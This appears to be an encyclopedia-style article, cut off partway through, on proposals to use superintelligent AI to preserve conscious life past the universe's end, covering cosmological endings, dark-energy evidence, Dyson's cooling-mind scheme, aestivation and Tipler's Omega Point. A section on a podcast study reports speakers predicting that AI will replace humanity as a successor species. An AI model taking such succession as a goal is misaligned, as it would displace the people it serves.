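# Superintelligent AI as a way for consciousness to survive the end of the universe: the "lifeboat" proposals and their critics

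## The argument in outline and the ways the universe could end

A lifeboat proposal is a plan for using advanced technology, usually artificial intelligence, to carry conscious life past an ending that would otherwise destroy it. Some of these endings are local, such as the death of the Sun, and others affect the whole universe. Work on the problem dates back at least to 1979, when the physicist Freeman Dyson asked how life might continue in a universe that keeps getting colder. The label "lifeboat" comes from another physicist, Michio Kaku, who imagined a civilisation escaping a dying universe into a different one. More recent proposals usually rely on a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

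The physics varies a good deal from one proposal to the next, and so does what they would save. Most of them still rest on some version of the same argument:

1. Conscious life has value.
2. It is better that conscious life lasts.
3. Every natural home for conscious life will end.
4. Survival past those endings is physically possible.
5. Only superintelligence could achieve it.

### What the premises claim

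Consciousness here means subjective experience. A being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. Few people dispute that conscious life has value. If that value lies in experience, then a future full of intelligent machines that feel nothing, however long they run, is a failure.

Someone can value every conscious life and still doubt premise 2, because they may not think a longer succession of such lives is better than a shorter one. That judgment depends on whether they add up well-being across everyone who ever lives (the total view) or count only what is better for people who exist or will exist anyway (a person-affecting view). Longtermists hold that effects on the far future matter greatly, or most, in deciding what to do now. They usually accept some form of premise 2 and make the separate claim that it should guide present choices.

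Premise 3 refers to the end of the universe, which the life-extension researcher Turchin defines in *How to Survive the End of the Universe* as the end of the conditions that allow ordered chains of cause and effect, and so uninterrupted computation. Something may still exist afterwards. If the universe collapsed and a new Big Bang followed, there would still be a world, but all or almost all information about the old one would be lost. This is the sense of "end" that matters to the argument, which concerns the survival of minds and memories.

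Premise 4 has the weakest support. Turchin concedes that choosing a way out would first require perfect knowledge of high-energy physics, and he cites the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder's view that studying quantum gravity would take a particle accelerator the size of the Milky Way. So nobody can now show whether the premise is true. It is also in tension with premise 3. The more thoroughly an ending destroys every structure in the universe, the more confident we can be that no natural home for consciousness will remain, but the harder it is to see how anything could survive.

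The word "only" in premise 5 is probably too strong. A civilisation that could travel between stars would outlive its own sun, and nothing in known physics limits such travel to a superintelligence. The weaker premise that superintelligence would improve the odds of survival is much easier to believe, but it supports a weaker conclusion.

### Four conclusions

People have drawn at least four conclusions from these five premises about what humanity should do: build superintelligence, build it sooner, give it the goal of surviving the end of the universe, and accept it as humanity's replacement. None of these follows from the premises alone, and a reader can accept one while rejecting the others.

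Deciding whether to build superintelligence requires comparing the chance that it would rescue consciousness with the danger it would pose. The standard term for that danger is existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. If a superintelligence had a substantial chance of killing everyone this century, building it would mean accepting a near-term risk in return for help with a problem at least a billion years away. That might still be worthwhile, but only if the chance of rescue were high enough and the rescue could not wait for a safer design.

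Most of the ways the universe could end give little reason to build superintelligent AI sooner. Earth has about a billion years before the Sun makes it uninhabitable, and a century of extra caution would use up one ten-millionth of that. An argument for speed has to rest on some other harm from delay, such as the loss of stars that the expansion of the universe carries out of reach each year, or the risk of an ending that could come without warning.

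Giving a superintelligence the goal of surviving the end is a more modest proposal, because it assumes that somebody will build one anyway. Turchin offers a reason to decide on this goal early. On some optimistic models, humanity could launch self-copying probes at near light speed within a few hundred years. Once spread out, the probes would find it difficult to communicate or coordinate, and some ways of preventing the end would need coordination on a very large scale. A goal left out at launch might therefore be hard to add later. This reasoning depends on the large assumption that designers can give a superintelligence a lasting goal of their choosing.

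The replacement conclusion is the most demanding, because it requires that the AI be conscious and that its survival be worth about as much as that of human beings or their descendants. The premises mention only "conscious life", so they neither rule this out nor establish it.

### AI as rescuer and AI as survivor

The phrase "AI saves consciousness" can mean two different things. In the first, the AI designs the ships, works out the physics or runs the machinery, and the conscious beings who survive are people, their descendants and perhaps animals. The AI itself need not be conscious. In the second, the AI is the conscious being that survives, and humans may be long gone.

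The difference determines what would count as success. A rescuer succeeds if its passengers live, even if it has no inner life, but a survivor with no inner life preserves nothing that matters under premise 1. The two are easy to confuse. Turchin, for example, defines the "we" who might survive as human-originated intelligence with at least some of our values, which covers human beings, digital copies of human minds and AI systems made by humans. Because this definition doesn't mention consciousness, a universe without any experience could satisfy it.

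The two pictures do converge in the very distant future. Turchin describes a possible period in which the only remaining structures are atoms of positronium, each made of an electron and its antiparticle and each larger than the present universe, carrying out ever slower computations. No human body would survive that period, so any passengers a rescuer saved for that long would first have to become computations, and would end up resembling an AI. The rescue would then preserve consciousness only if computations of that kind can be conscious.

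The same ambiguity turns up in public argument about AI. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) used a group of language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview programme that has hosted many AI researchers and executives. The original paper, from December 2025, drew on 463 transcripts. A revision of September 2026 groups the arguments about existential risk under five questions, one of which is whether advanced AI is humanity's protector or its successor. On that question, it counts 20 optimistic chains of reasoning in 7 distinct lines of argument, and 16 pessimistic chains in 6. Optimistic chains outnumber pessimistic ones on only one of the other four questions.

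The largest optimistic group has 6 chains from 5 speakers, who expect superintelligence to deal with nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and similar threats, all much nearer than the death of the Sun. Another 4 chains, from 4 speakers, are closer to a lifeboat proposal. These speakers say machines can hibernate, repair themselves and reproduce synthetic life, so the machines can carry Earth-origin life and a human legacy into space even if biological humans die. A further 2 chains, from 2 speakers, involve sending out copies of life with the help of DNA storage and 3D printing. One speaker described AI as an extension of life's resistance to entropy.

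On the pessimistic side, 6 speakers predict in 7 chains that AI will make humans obsolete and take over as the successor species. In another 3 chains, two speakers warn that advanced AI or other destructive technology could wipe out every conscious mind, and with them all value. They use premise 1 of the lifeboat argument as a reason to fear such technology.

Two speakers, whose 2 chains fall among the pessimistic ones, reasoned that machines will outlast humans over cosmological time because machines can hibernate and repair themselves, while humans are fragile. The 4 optimistic chains start from nearly the same facts. In the original paper, Truong and colleagues found that moral premises were the root of only 1.23 per cent of the disagreements about existential risk, against the 15.13 per cent that their share of all premises would predict. Values seem to divide people more on succession,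 since people can agree that machines will outlast us and disagree about whether that is good. But the numbers are small, and podcast guests don't represent the public. Language models assigned the labels "optimistic" and "pessimistic", so some of the contrast may come from the labelling.

### The endings and their dates

Premise 3 covers endings that differ enormously in date and in how well anyone understands them.

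| Ending | When | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Earth becomes uninhabitable | About 1 billion years from now | High: the Sun is slowly getting brighter |
| The Sun's death | About 5 billion years | High: other stars show the same life cycle |
| The last stars | Star formation stops within roughly 1 to 100 trillion years; the smallest stars burn for about 10 trillion years more | High for the rough scale, if no abrupt ending comes first |
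| Black-hole evaporation and heat death | Between 10¹⁰⁰ and 10²⁰⁰ years | Moderate: it follows from accepted theory, but nobody has seen a black hole evaporate |
| Big Crunch | No agreed date | Low: dark energy would have to change a great deal |
| Big Rip | About 20 billion years in one model | Low: dark energy would have to grow stronger |
| Vacuum decay | Any time, or never | Very uncertain: one argument puts the chance below 1 per cent in the next billion years |

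The first four rows of the table are stages of one slow process. Galaxies run out of the gas that makes new stars, and the existing stars burn down to white dwarfs, neutron stars and black holes. These remnants may fall apart if protons decay, which no experiment has shown. Black holes lose their mass as faint radiation over immense spans of time. Heat death follows, when no energy differences remain that could power life or computation. Turchin, whose range of dates the table uses, points out that heat death is strictly an end of matter and processes, since space keeps expanding.

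The other three endings are abrupt. In a Big Crunch, gravity overcomes the expansion and everything collapses into a singularity. In a Big Rip, the expansion accelerates so fast that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. The 20-billion-year date comes from a model that Robert Caldwell, Marc Kamionkowski and Nevin Weinberg published in 2003. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical change of empty space to a lower-energy state. It would start at a single point and spread at nearly the speed of light, so nobody would see it coming, and it would destroy every structure it met.

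Turchin attributes the 1 per cent figure for vacuum decay to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose estimate covers any cosmological catastrophe. The estimate is based on how late humanity appears in the history of the universe. If such catastrophes were common, few regions would last long enough to produce late arrivals, and most observers would live on planets that formed early. Our late position is therefore evidence that such catastrophes are rare. Turchin also cites research suggesting that small black holes could trigger vacuum decay, which makes it the only ending in the table that somebody might conceivably cause.

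He also lists stranger possibilities, such as the shutdown of a simulation we unknowingly live in. These have no predicted dates and hardly any evidence, so they add little support to premise 3.

Of the endings in the table, scientists are most certain about those of Earth and the Sun, but superintelligence is least necessary for surviving these, because moving to another star would be enough. The endings that might require a mind far beyond ours are either extremely distant or so uncertain that they may never happen. A plan for the wrong ending could also be useless. For example, a method that draws power from a collapsing universe would not help a civilisation freezing in an expanding one.

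### Whether dark energy is weakening

Which of these fates occurs depends mainly on dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, which makes up about 70 per cent of the universe's energy content. The standard cosmological model, ΛCDM (Λ for a constant dark energy, CDM for cold dark matter), assumes that the density of dark energy never changes.

Physicists test the assumption by measuring w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density. If *a* is the scale of the universe, with *a* = 1 today, the density varies as *a* to the power −3(1 + w) for a fixed w. At w = −1 the exponent is zero and the density stays constant. Dark energy thins out as space expands if w is above −1 and grows denser if w is below −1, which is how a Big Rip would happen. To let w change over time, cosmologists commonly write w(a) = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a), where w₀ is the value today and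 wₐ sets how much w has changed.

The best-known evidence for a change comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which sits on a telescope in Arizona. Sound waves in the early universe left a preferred spacing between galaxies, which is now about 500 million light-years. DESI maps galaxies to find this spacing. Astronomers use its apparent size at different distances, and so at different times in the past, to work out how the universe has expanded.

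In March 2025 the DESI collaboration published results from its first three years of observations, covering more than 14 million galaxies and quasars. *DESI DR2 Results II* (2025) reports that a constant dark energy fits the DESI data well on their own. Combined with measurements of the cosmic microwave background, the afterglow of the Big Bang, the data favour a changing dark energy at 3.1 sigma, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a departure about once in 500 tries. Adding exploding stars, which astronomers use as distance markers, gives 2.8 to 4.2 sigma, depending on the catalogue. *Probing dynamical dark energy with late-time data* (2026) lists 2.8 sigma with Pantheon+, 3.8 with Union3 and 4.2 with DESY5. Physicists normally wait for 5 sigma before they claim a discovery.

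The signal has at least persisted as the data grew. DESI's first-year release, combined with microwave background data, gave a 2.6 sigma signal, according to Centrum.cz's *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě*. *Dynamical Dark Energy in light of the DESI DR2 Baryonic Acoustic Oscillations* (2025), which used a different method from the DESI collaboration's, also found that the larger second release did not weaken the evidence.

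But the strength of the result varies from 2.8 to 4.2 sigma depending on the choice of supernova catalogue, which is a reason to suspect the catalogues. A Russian-language news item, takoekino.pro's *Космологи усомнились в признаках меняющейся темной энергии*, describes a check by Samsuzzaman Afroz and Suvodip Mukherjee of the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research. General relativity fixes a relation between distances judged by brightness and distances judged by apparent size. When the two physicists compared Pantheon+ with DESI, the relation failed by an amount that varied with cosmic epoch, which points to an unnoticed error in at least one data set. Once they allowed for the mismatch, the evidence for changing dark energy weakened noticeably and a constant dark energy fitted the data again. Their test concerns the supernovae, so it does not affect the 3.1 sigma result from DESI and the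 microwave background, which *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026) treats as the most robust figure.

Opinion remained unsettled through 2026. DESI completed its planned five-year survey, with more than 47 million galaxies and quasars. In April the astrophysicist Kev Abazajian told reporters that the statistical significance was not yet high enough, according to tportal's *Najveća 3D mapa svemira bi mogla slomiti modernu kozmologiju*. In August Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) reported that a new result had moved part of the evidence back towards the standard model. In November Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) covered the final results of a separate 20-year galaxy survey, which do not quite fit the standard model either. Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for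 Scotland, told Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, that she was "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected. The analysis of all five years of DESI data should follow in 2027.

If dark energy is weakening, a Big Rip is less likely, because the best fits have w rising over time. With DESI and the microwave background, wₐ is −1.75 ± 0.58, so w would have been about 0.9 lower when the universe was half its present scale. Weakening alone would not cause a Big Crunch. In a spatially flat universe, which observations suggest ours is, the expansion would slow forever without reversing if dark energy faded to nothing. For the universe to collapse, dark energy would have to pass through zero and start pulling inwards. Schilling calls a Big Crunch a "remote possibility", and even that requires extending into the future a formula supported only by data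 from the past.

More immediately for lifeboat proposals, dark energy affects how much matter and energy a civilisation could gather and how cold it could get. If dark energy stays constant, galaxies beyond our own region will move permanently out of reach over roughly the next 150 billion years, and space will never cool below a certain minimum temperature. If dark energy fades away, heat death still comes, but a civilisation that plans to live slowly on stored energy could store more and use it at lower temperatures. Turchin mentions a proposal by the physicist Dan Hooper that an advanced civilisation should bring distant stars home before the expansion carries them out of reach, which might increase its available mass a thousandfold. If dark energy fades, those stars would stay within reach for longer, so there would be less reason to hurry.

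## Dyson and aestivation: thinking slowly in a cooling universe

The plan to live slowly on stored energy comes from lectures that Freeman Dyson gave at New York University in autumn 1978 and published the following year as *Time without end*. Dyson had found very few papers about the end of the universe, most of them apologetic or joking in tone, and he wanted to treat the subject quantitatively. He assumed that the universe expands forever without accelerating and that protons never decay. He chose stable protons for simplicity, but the assumption matters because all matter would otherwise eventually dissolve into radiation.

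Dyson concluded that a society in such a universe could have unlimited experience on a limited store of energy. It would have to keep getting colder, think ever more slowly and sleep for a growing share of the time.

### Dyson's derivation

A human body stops working if it cools by more than a few degrees, so the argument applies only to some other kind of mind. Dyson's working hypothesis was that consciousness depends on the structure of a living thing and not on its material. A mind could then move into a computer, or into a cloud of charged dust grains. If consciousness requires flesh, life would have to stay warm and would eventually run out of energy.

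He added a scaling rule. If someone copies a creature quantum state by quantum state, multiplies all its energies by a factor λ, and puts the copy in surroundings λ times as warm, then under this rule the copy has the same experiences as the original, at λ times the speed. The rule is plausible because in quantum mechanics lower energies mean slower change, but Dyson knew of no experiment that could test it.

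From there the derivation takes four steps:

1. A mind's subjective time runs at a rate proportional to its temperature T. A person at about 300 kelvin (K) has roughly one "moment of consciousness" per second. The same mind at 3 K would have one every 100 seconds.
2. Its power use is proportional to T². Each moment produces a fixed amount of entropy (disorder), Q, which Dyson calls the creature's complexity. Expelling that entropy at temperature T takes an energy of about kQT, where k is Boltzmann's constant. A colder mind spends less on each moment and also has fewer moments per second.
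3. The heat it can radiate into space falls as T³. Halving the temperature divides heat production by four but the capacity to radiate by eight, so below some temperature the mind produces heat faster than it can lose it.
4. The mind must therefore hibernate while its radiator keeps working. If it is awake for a share g of the time, its average heat production is proportional to gT². This stays within the T³ limit as long as g falls in proportion to T.

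If T falls as t⁻ᵖ, where t is the age of the universe, and g falls equally fast, then experience accumulates at a rate proportional to gT, or t⁻²ᵖ. The society uses energy at a rate proportional to gT², or t⁻³ᵖ. Over endless time, a rate that shrinks as t⁻ⁿ adds up to a finite total if n is greater than 1 and to an infinite total otherwise. So total energy use is finite if p is greater than 1/3, and total experience is infinite if p is no greater than 1/2. Any p between 1/3 and 1/2 gives both. The background radiation from the Big Bang cools faster than the society does in Dyson's universe, so the society always has a colder sky to radiate heat into.

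For example, if p = 0.4 and t is measured in multiples of the universe's present age, a society that starts today at 300 K will have experienced 5(t⁰·² − 1) present ages of the universe by time t. It will have used 5(1 − t⁻⁰·²) times the energy needed to stay awake at 300 K for one such age. Its experienced time grows without limit, but its total energy use never exceeds five times that amount.

| Age of the universe (today = 1) | Society's temperature | Share of time awake | Total experience (present ages of the universe) | Share of all energy used |
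|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 K | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| 10⁵ | 3 K | 1% | 45 | 90% |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.03 K | 0.01% | 495 | 99% |
| 10¹⁵ | 0.0003 K | 0.0001% | 4,995 | 99.9% |

Dyson worked through p = 3/8, which requires a little more energy. He estimated Q at 10²³ bits for one human being, based on a person giving off about 200 watts at 300 K, and at 10³³ bits for humanity as a whole. A society as complex as ours would then need about 6 × 10³⁰ joules to live forever. Dyson described this as eight hours of the Sun's output, though at the Sun's present brightness it is closer to four and a half. The energy of a whole galaxy could support a society about 10²⁴ times as complex.

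The calculation does not include a design for such a creature. Dyson said he had no idea whether anything could function as a nerve, muscle or eye at extremely low temperatures. He claimed only that known physics did not rule the strategy out.

### Why acceleration breaks the result

Observations of supernovae in the late 1990s showed that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. In the standard forecast, which *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) summarises, the density of matter tends to zero and the universe settles into smooth exponential expansion. Every observer is then surrounded by a spherical horizon, and no new signal can reach them from beyond it. Quantum theory predicts that this horizon gives off a faint thermal glow, as the horizon of a black hole does. If dark energy is constant, the temperature of the glow is constant too. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg,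 Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) puts this temperature at 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ K. The afterglow of the Big Bang will cool below it in about 1.4 trillion years, after which the sky will get no colder.

Even this tiny minimum temperature is enough to overturn Dyson's result. Dividing a mind's power use by its rate of experience gives the energy each moment requires, kQT. The waking share g cancels out, so sleeping longer doesn't reduce that energy. Dyson's society could live forever only because T, and with it the energy per moment, kept falling towards zero. If T has a minimum, the energy per moment does too, so a finite store of energy can supply only a finite number of moments.

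The physicists Krauss and Starkman drew this conclusion in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000). They also ruled out using the horizon's glow as a power source, because cooling an object that the glow had warmed would take more energy than the warming had supplied. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), which cites Dyson on the point, Dyson's scenario does not work if the acceleration continues.

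The limit is a long way off, however. On the p = 0.4 schedule, the society would cool to the horizon temperature when the universe was about 10⁹⁰ years old, after some 7 × 10²⁶ years of experience. Other problems would come much sooner. Dyson calculated that after 10⁶⁵ years even solid rock flows like a liquid, because its atoms tunnel past one another. Krauss and Starkman acknowledge that their limits may matter more to philosophy than to practice.

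They also argued that Dyson's strategy would fail in a universe whose expansion does not accelerate. One objection is that a hibernating society needs an alarm clock to wake it, and the clock needs power. If the clock obeys the same scaling rule as the sleepers, it has its own minimum working temperature. Any clock made from a finite amount of matter will also eventually break through random heat or quantum effects, with no one awake to repair it.

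Sandberg and colleagues give a partial answer, citing earlier work by two of them on backup copies. A system that keeps adding backups has some chance of lasting forever, even if the number grows only as the logarithm of time. A society with limited matter can't add backups forever, but logarithmic growth is so slow that a modest number could last it a very long time. The alarm clock is therefore a much more serious problem for eternal life than for a very long one.

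The other main objection is that memory is finite. A limited amount of matter has a limited number of states, so it can hold only a limited number of different thoughts. To keep having new ones, a mind must erase old ones, and erasing produces heat. Each time a system gives off heat, it drops to a state of lower energy. A finite system has a lowest state, separated by an energy gap from the next one up, and when the surroundings become much colder than that gap, the system can no longer exchange energy with them. It could still store information but not process it. Krauss and Starkman grant that a mind might reshuffle the same data forever, but they don't count that as life.

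### The replies to Krauss and Starkman

Dyson (2001), in *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, answered that both sides could be right, because they were assuming different kinds of life. He conceded that digital life, which stores information in separate states such as ones and zeros, must end, but thought that analog life, which uses continuously varying quantities, might not. His example was the Black Cloud from a novel by the astronomer Fred Hoyle, an intelligent cloud of dust grains that interact through electric and magnetic forces. The cloud expands as it cools, and the number of quantum states open to each grain grows as the cloud's size to the power 3/2, so the energy gap that freezes a digital mind never appears.

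If Dyson is right, a digital computer would be the wrong place to put minds meant to last forever, and he said he would choose the cloud over silicon chips every time. But his reply depends on the cloud being able to grow without limit. With constant dark energy, a cloud bigger than the horizon could no longer exchange signals with its own edges, and the horizon temperature would still set a minimum energy for each moment of thought. The essay answers the argument about energy gaps but does not discuss the alarm clock.

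The physicists Freese and Kinney, in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, questioned whether dark energy is constant. The horizon temperature is proportional to the expansion rate H, and H changes according to

dH/dt = −(3/2)(1 + w)H²,

where w is again dark energy's pressure-to-density ratio. At w = −1 the right-hand side is zero, so H and the horizon temperature stay fixed. At any constant w above −1, both eventually fall as 1/t. Dyson's society needs to cool only as t⁻ᵖ, with p below 1/2, so the sky stays colder than the society and his strategy works again, even though the universe is accelerating.

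The result holds for w = −0.99, or for any constant value however slightly above −1. No measurement is perfectly precise, so astronomers could never show that w is exactly −1 and that life must therefore end. The galaxy survey DESI has found hints that dark energy is weakening, which is encouraging for Dyson's strategy. But these hints suggest that w changes over time, and Freese and Kinney say they cannot draw a general conclusion for all such cases. For one family of models, in which a slowly changing field drives the acceleration, they find that some versions allow unlimited life and others don't.

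Freese and Kinney also answer the lowest-state argument. The size of the horizon sets the lowest energy that a quantum state can have. If the horizon keeps growing, new states of lower energy keep becoming available, and a society can go on shedding heat. Freese and Kinney call this speculative, and doubt whether a system with an endless supply of states still counts as finite. They accept that the society's memory would be finite as long as the expansion accelerates, because new material for building memory would be out of reach. Life as a whole might then continue forever, although no individual could.

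Dyson had considered the same problem in 1979. He thought immortality would hardly be worth having if people eventually had to erase all trace of their origins to make room for new experience. He proposed storing memories in quantities such as the angle between two stars, which astronomers could measure ever more precisely as the stars moved apart. The capacity of this memory would grow as the logarithm of time, so an immortal society could add to its permanent knowledge only very slowly.

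### What a finite store of energy can buy

If dark energy is constant, the aim has to change from unlimited experience to as much experience as possible. Dyson's schedule is poorly suited to that. In the example above, the society uses 90 per cent of its energy before it has cooled to 3 K, while each moment of experience still takes a lot of energy. It would get more experience by saving nearly all its energy until the sky is as cold as it will ever be.

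The physicist Rolf Landauer supplied the standard way to measure the possible gain. Erasing a bit of information turns two possible states into one, which lowers the entropy of the memory. Total entropy cannot fall, so at least as much entropy must go somewhere else. If it goes into surroundings at temperature T, the eraser must spend at least

E = kT ln 2

for each bit. This is Landauer's limit. Like the cost of a moment in Dyson's calculation, it is proportional to temperature.

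Converting one solar mass entirely into energy yields 1.8 × 10⁴⁷ joules. At the background radiation's current temperature of about 3 K, erasing a bit takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²³ joules, so that energy could erase about 6 × 10⁶⁹ bits. The last column of the table uses Dyson's figure of 10³³ bits per second to show how long the same energy could sustain a society like ours.

| Temperature | When the sky reaches it | Erasures from one solar mass | Years of experience for a society like ours |
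|---|---|---|---|
| 3 K | Now | 6 × 10⁶⁹ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| 10⁻⁸ K | In about 270 billion years | 2 × 10⁷⁸ | 6 × 10³⁷ |
| 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ K | In about 1.4 trillion years | 7 × 10⁹⁹ | 2 × 10⁵⁹ |

These are upper limits, because nobody knows how to turn a whole star into useful energy. An ordinary star releases only about 0.07 per cent of its mass as energy over its lifetime, which would still be enough for about 4 × 10⁶⁶ erasures at 3 K.

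Landauer's limit applies only to steps that destroy information. A computer can in principle avoid such steps by keeping all its intermediate results, copying out the answer and then running the calculation backwards to its starting state. Most operations of such a machine, called a reversible computer, need not produce entropy. *The Beginning and the End* describes a proposal to use one to simulate a new universe, on a collection of matter that drifts forever into emptier space.

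Reversible computing allows more computation from a given supply of energy, but not an infinite amount. Writing new results requires blank memory, and blanking memory uses energy. Heat and quantum tunnelling cause errors, and correcting an error means erasing it. Real machines also lose energy to friction, which increases with speed. Over a long enough life, a mind has to both correct mistakes and forget things. The erasure counts in the table limit how often it can do so, rather than its total number of thoughts, since a good reversible computer could perform a great many operations for each erasure.

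### Sleeping until the universe is cold

Some animals aestivate, or sleep through a hot summer. Sandberg and colleagues suggested that advanced civilisations may be doing something similar. These civilisations would spread out, secure their supplies, shut down nearly all activity and wait for the universe to cool. Waiting would multiply the number of bits they could erase by about 10³⁰. At that rate, the mass of the Earth would support more computation in the far future than the observable universe would today.

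The authors were trying to explain why astronomers see no signs of aliens. For that purpose they needed six assumptions:

- some civilisations matured long before ours
- they can expand over large volumes of space
- they can coordinate internally
- they can hold their territory against others
- at least some of them choose to aestivate
- the sleepers are hard to see

A lifeboat plan for humanity's descendants needs fewer of these assumptions. The plan does not depend on whether aliens exist or whether anyone can see them sleeping. Coordination and defence still matter, because a sleeping civilisation could lose its supplies to rebels or newcomers. Sandberg and colleagues expect such a civilisation to leave machines on guard.

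A civilisation would also have to choose how cold to run. Its own waste heat warms it, so it can come close to the horizon temperature only by working extremely slowly. The total number of erasures rises as power falls, but only as the fourth root, so running at a ten-thousandth of the power yields ten times as many. Sandberg and colleagues consider a civilisation the size of a supercluster, about 50 million parsecs (160 million light-years) in radius, that uses up its ordinary matter in one of three ways:

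- Over 10³³ years it would run at 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ K. The paper gives a total of 10⁸⁰ erasures, but its own figures for power and temperature imply about 10⁹⁰.
- At 10⁻⁸ K it would need only about as much power as a large power station, and would achieve 10⁹³ erasures over 5.7 × 10⁴⁴ years.
- Near the horizon temperature it could reach 10¹¹⁵, but after every erasure it would have to pause for about 10¹⁷ years to get rid of the heat.

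Sandberg and colleagues regard 10⁻⁸ K as the most realistic temperature. Below it, errors come mainly from quantum tunnelling, which further cooling does not reduce. But the matter would have to survive for more than 10⁴⁴ years, and they mention proton decay after 10³⁴ years as a possible deadline.

Waiting is also risky, because a catastrophe could destroy the civilisation first. The estimate discussed earlier puts the chance of vacuum decay, or any similar cosmic catastrophe, below 1 per cent per billion years. If the true figure were at that limit, the chance of surviving for 1.4 trillion years would be less than one in a million. The expected number of erasures would still be far higher for a civilisation that waited, because waiting multiplies the number it could perform by so much. Someone who mainly wants consciousness to continue might reasonably choose not to wait. But the civilisation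 could also hedge by using 1 per cent of its energy now, which would reduce what it could do later by only 1 per cent.

### Does a civilisation need to wait?

The sharpest criticism came from Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*. Charles Bennett had published the basic method of reversible computing in 1973. He and his co-authors accept Landauer's limit but argue that Sandberg and colleagues applied it to the wrong heat sink.

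Landauer's formula gives the minimum energy needed to push entropy into surroundings at temperature T, and Sandberg and colleagues took those surroundings to be the background radiation. But the present universe contains a great deal of matter that is far from maximum entropy and could absorb the entropy instead. The resource that matters is therefore negentropy, the gap between a system's actual entropy and the most it could have. One bit of negentropy can be used to erase one bit of error, whatever the temperature of the background radiation.

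Suppose a civilisation has two blocks of matter at different temperatures. An ideal heat engine between them can drive a machine that erases bits and puts the entropy into the colder block until the temperatures are equal. The number of bits erased depends only on how much entropy the blocks gain. No heat escapes to the sky, so the civilisation would gain nothing by waiting a trillion years to do this. A computer can also run cold before the sky does, because cooling is reversible in principle and the civilisation can recover the negentropy it spends.

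Waiting starts to pay only after the civilisation has brought all the matter it can reach to one common temperature. Its remaining resource is then the difference between the warm matter and the cooling sky. With matter at temperature T_R and the sky at T, the number of erasures is proportional to

T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T).

If the sky is one-tenth as warm as the matter, this comes to 6.7. At one-thousandth, it comes to 992, so a civilisation gains more by waiting. One that ran its engine continuously as the sky cooled would gain almost nothing after the first round, because it would never let a useful temperature difference build up. Bennett and colleagues argue that even at this stage, a civilisation could put off the choice by trapping some background radiation in an insulated box and using it as another block of matter.

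Their argument removes the reason to sleep now, but it leaves the value of a cold future largely intact, because in their own model the warm, worn-out matter still allows far more erasures when the sky is coldest. A civilisation could live an active life first and collect most of the bonus later if it let almost no heat leak away until then. To do that, it would have to control every interaction within its matter, and between its matter and the sky, for a trillion years. Bennett and colleagues also warn that their model leaves out the expansion of space, and that a more realistic one might undermine both sides' conclusions.

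### Gathering matter before it drifts away

Under either proposal, a civilisation with more matter can think for longer, so it has a reason to gather matter before the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach.

*Life Versus Dark Energy* (Hooper, 2018) works out how a civilisation could collect distant stars. It would surround each star with a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures nearly all of the star's light, and use that energy to push the star inwards. The best targets have between 0.2 and 1 times the mass of the Sun. Heavier stars would burn out on the way, and lighter ones produce too little power to outrun the expansion of the universe. At speeds of up to 10 per cent of the speed of light, the civilisation could collect suitable stars from within about 160 million light-years. Thirty billion years from now, the Local Group, the small collection of galaxies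 that includes the Milky Way, would have several thousand times as much starlight as it would otherwise.

These numbers are based on the assumptions that all of a star's light goes into its motion and that the civilisation reaches each star at the start of its life. If all its light were used this way for a billion years, a star like the Sun would reach 1.2 per cent of light speed. The simplest known method, reflecting the star's light in one direction with mirrors, would achieve less than a hundredth of that speed. To go faster, the civilisation would have to throw off part of the star as propellant. Hooper does not work out the engineering.

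Sandberg and colleagues also estimated how much mass colonists could gather by turning some matter into energy to send the rest home. At best, this multiplies the mass of a supercluster about 2,700 times, although only 7.7 per cent of the reachable mass survives the trip. If the colonists cannot use gas and dark matter as fuel, the yield falls by a factor of about a hundred. Even the 2,700-fold gain is tiny compared with the 10³⁰-fold gain from waiting.

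In *Securing Fuel for Our Frigid Cosmic Future*, Loeb (2018) thinks it would be easier to move the civilisation than the stars. He points out that nobody has the technology to move a star, and that Sun-like stars last only about ten billion years. The second objection is weak because Hooper's plan includes much smaller stars, and by Hooper's formula the smallest would last more than 500 billion years.

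But gravity has already gathered matter into clusters of galaxies, each with the mass of a thousand Milky Ways and bound tightly enough to resist the expansion. They contain stars of every size, including dwarfs with a tenth of the Sun's mass that shine for up to ten trillion years. The nearest is the Virgo cluster, about 50 million light-years away. Loeb says the journey requires ships that travel at more than 1 per cent of the speed of light, over a hundred times faster than any chemical rocket so far. At that speed the trip would take around five billion years, which leaves plenty of time before the expansion puts the cluster out of reach.

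## Tipler's Omega Point: unlimited thought in a collapsing universe

Dyson's plan needs a universe that keeps getting colder. Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Tulane University, argued that life would do better in one that collapses. Time runs out in such a universe, but the supply of energy grows without limit, and machines that think ever faster could fit an infinite number of thoughts into the time left. He took his name for the final state, the Omega Point, from the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. His fullest account is *The Physics of Immortality* (1994).

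The Omega Point idea grew out of the final anthropic principle, which Tipler and the cosmologist John Barrow proposed in 1986. It holds that intelligent information processing must arise in the universe and will then never die out. Other anthropic principles mostly state that observers can only find themselves where observers can exist, but the final version is a claim about the future, so it could be false.

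### Infinitely many steps in a finite time

Tipler (1989), in *The Omega Point as Eschaton*, set three conditions for life to continue forever:

1. Information processing continues along at least one path through spacetime until the end of time.
2. The total amount of processing whose results can reach that path is infinite.
3. The amount of stored information can grow without limit.

The third condition rules out a mind that runs forever by repeating itself. None of the three conditions is stated in years, because Tipler measures a life by the number of thoughts in it.

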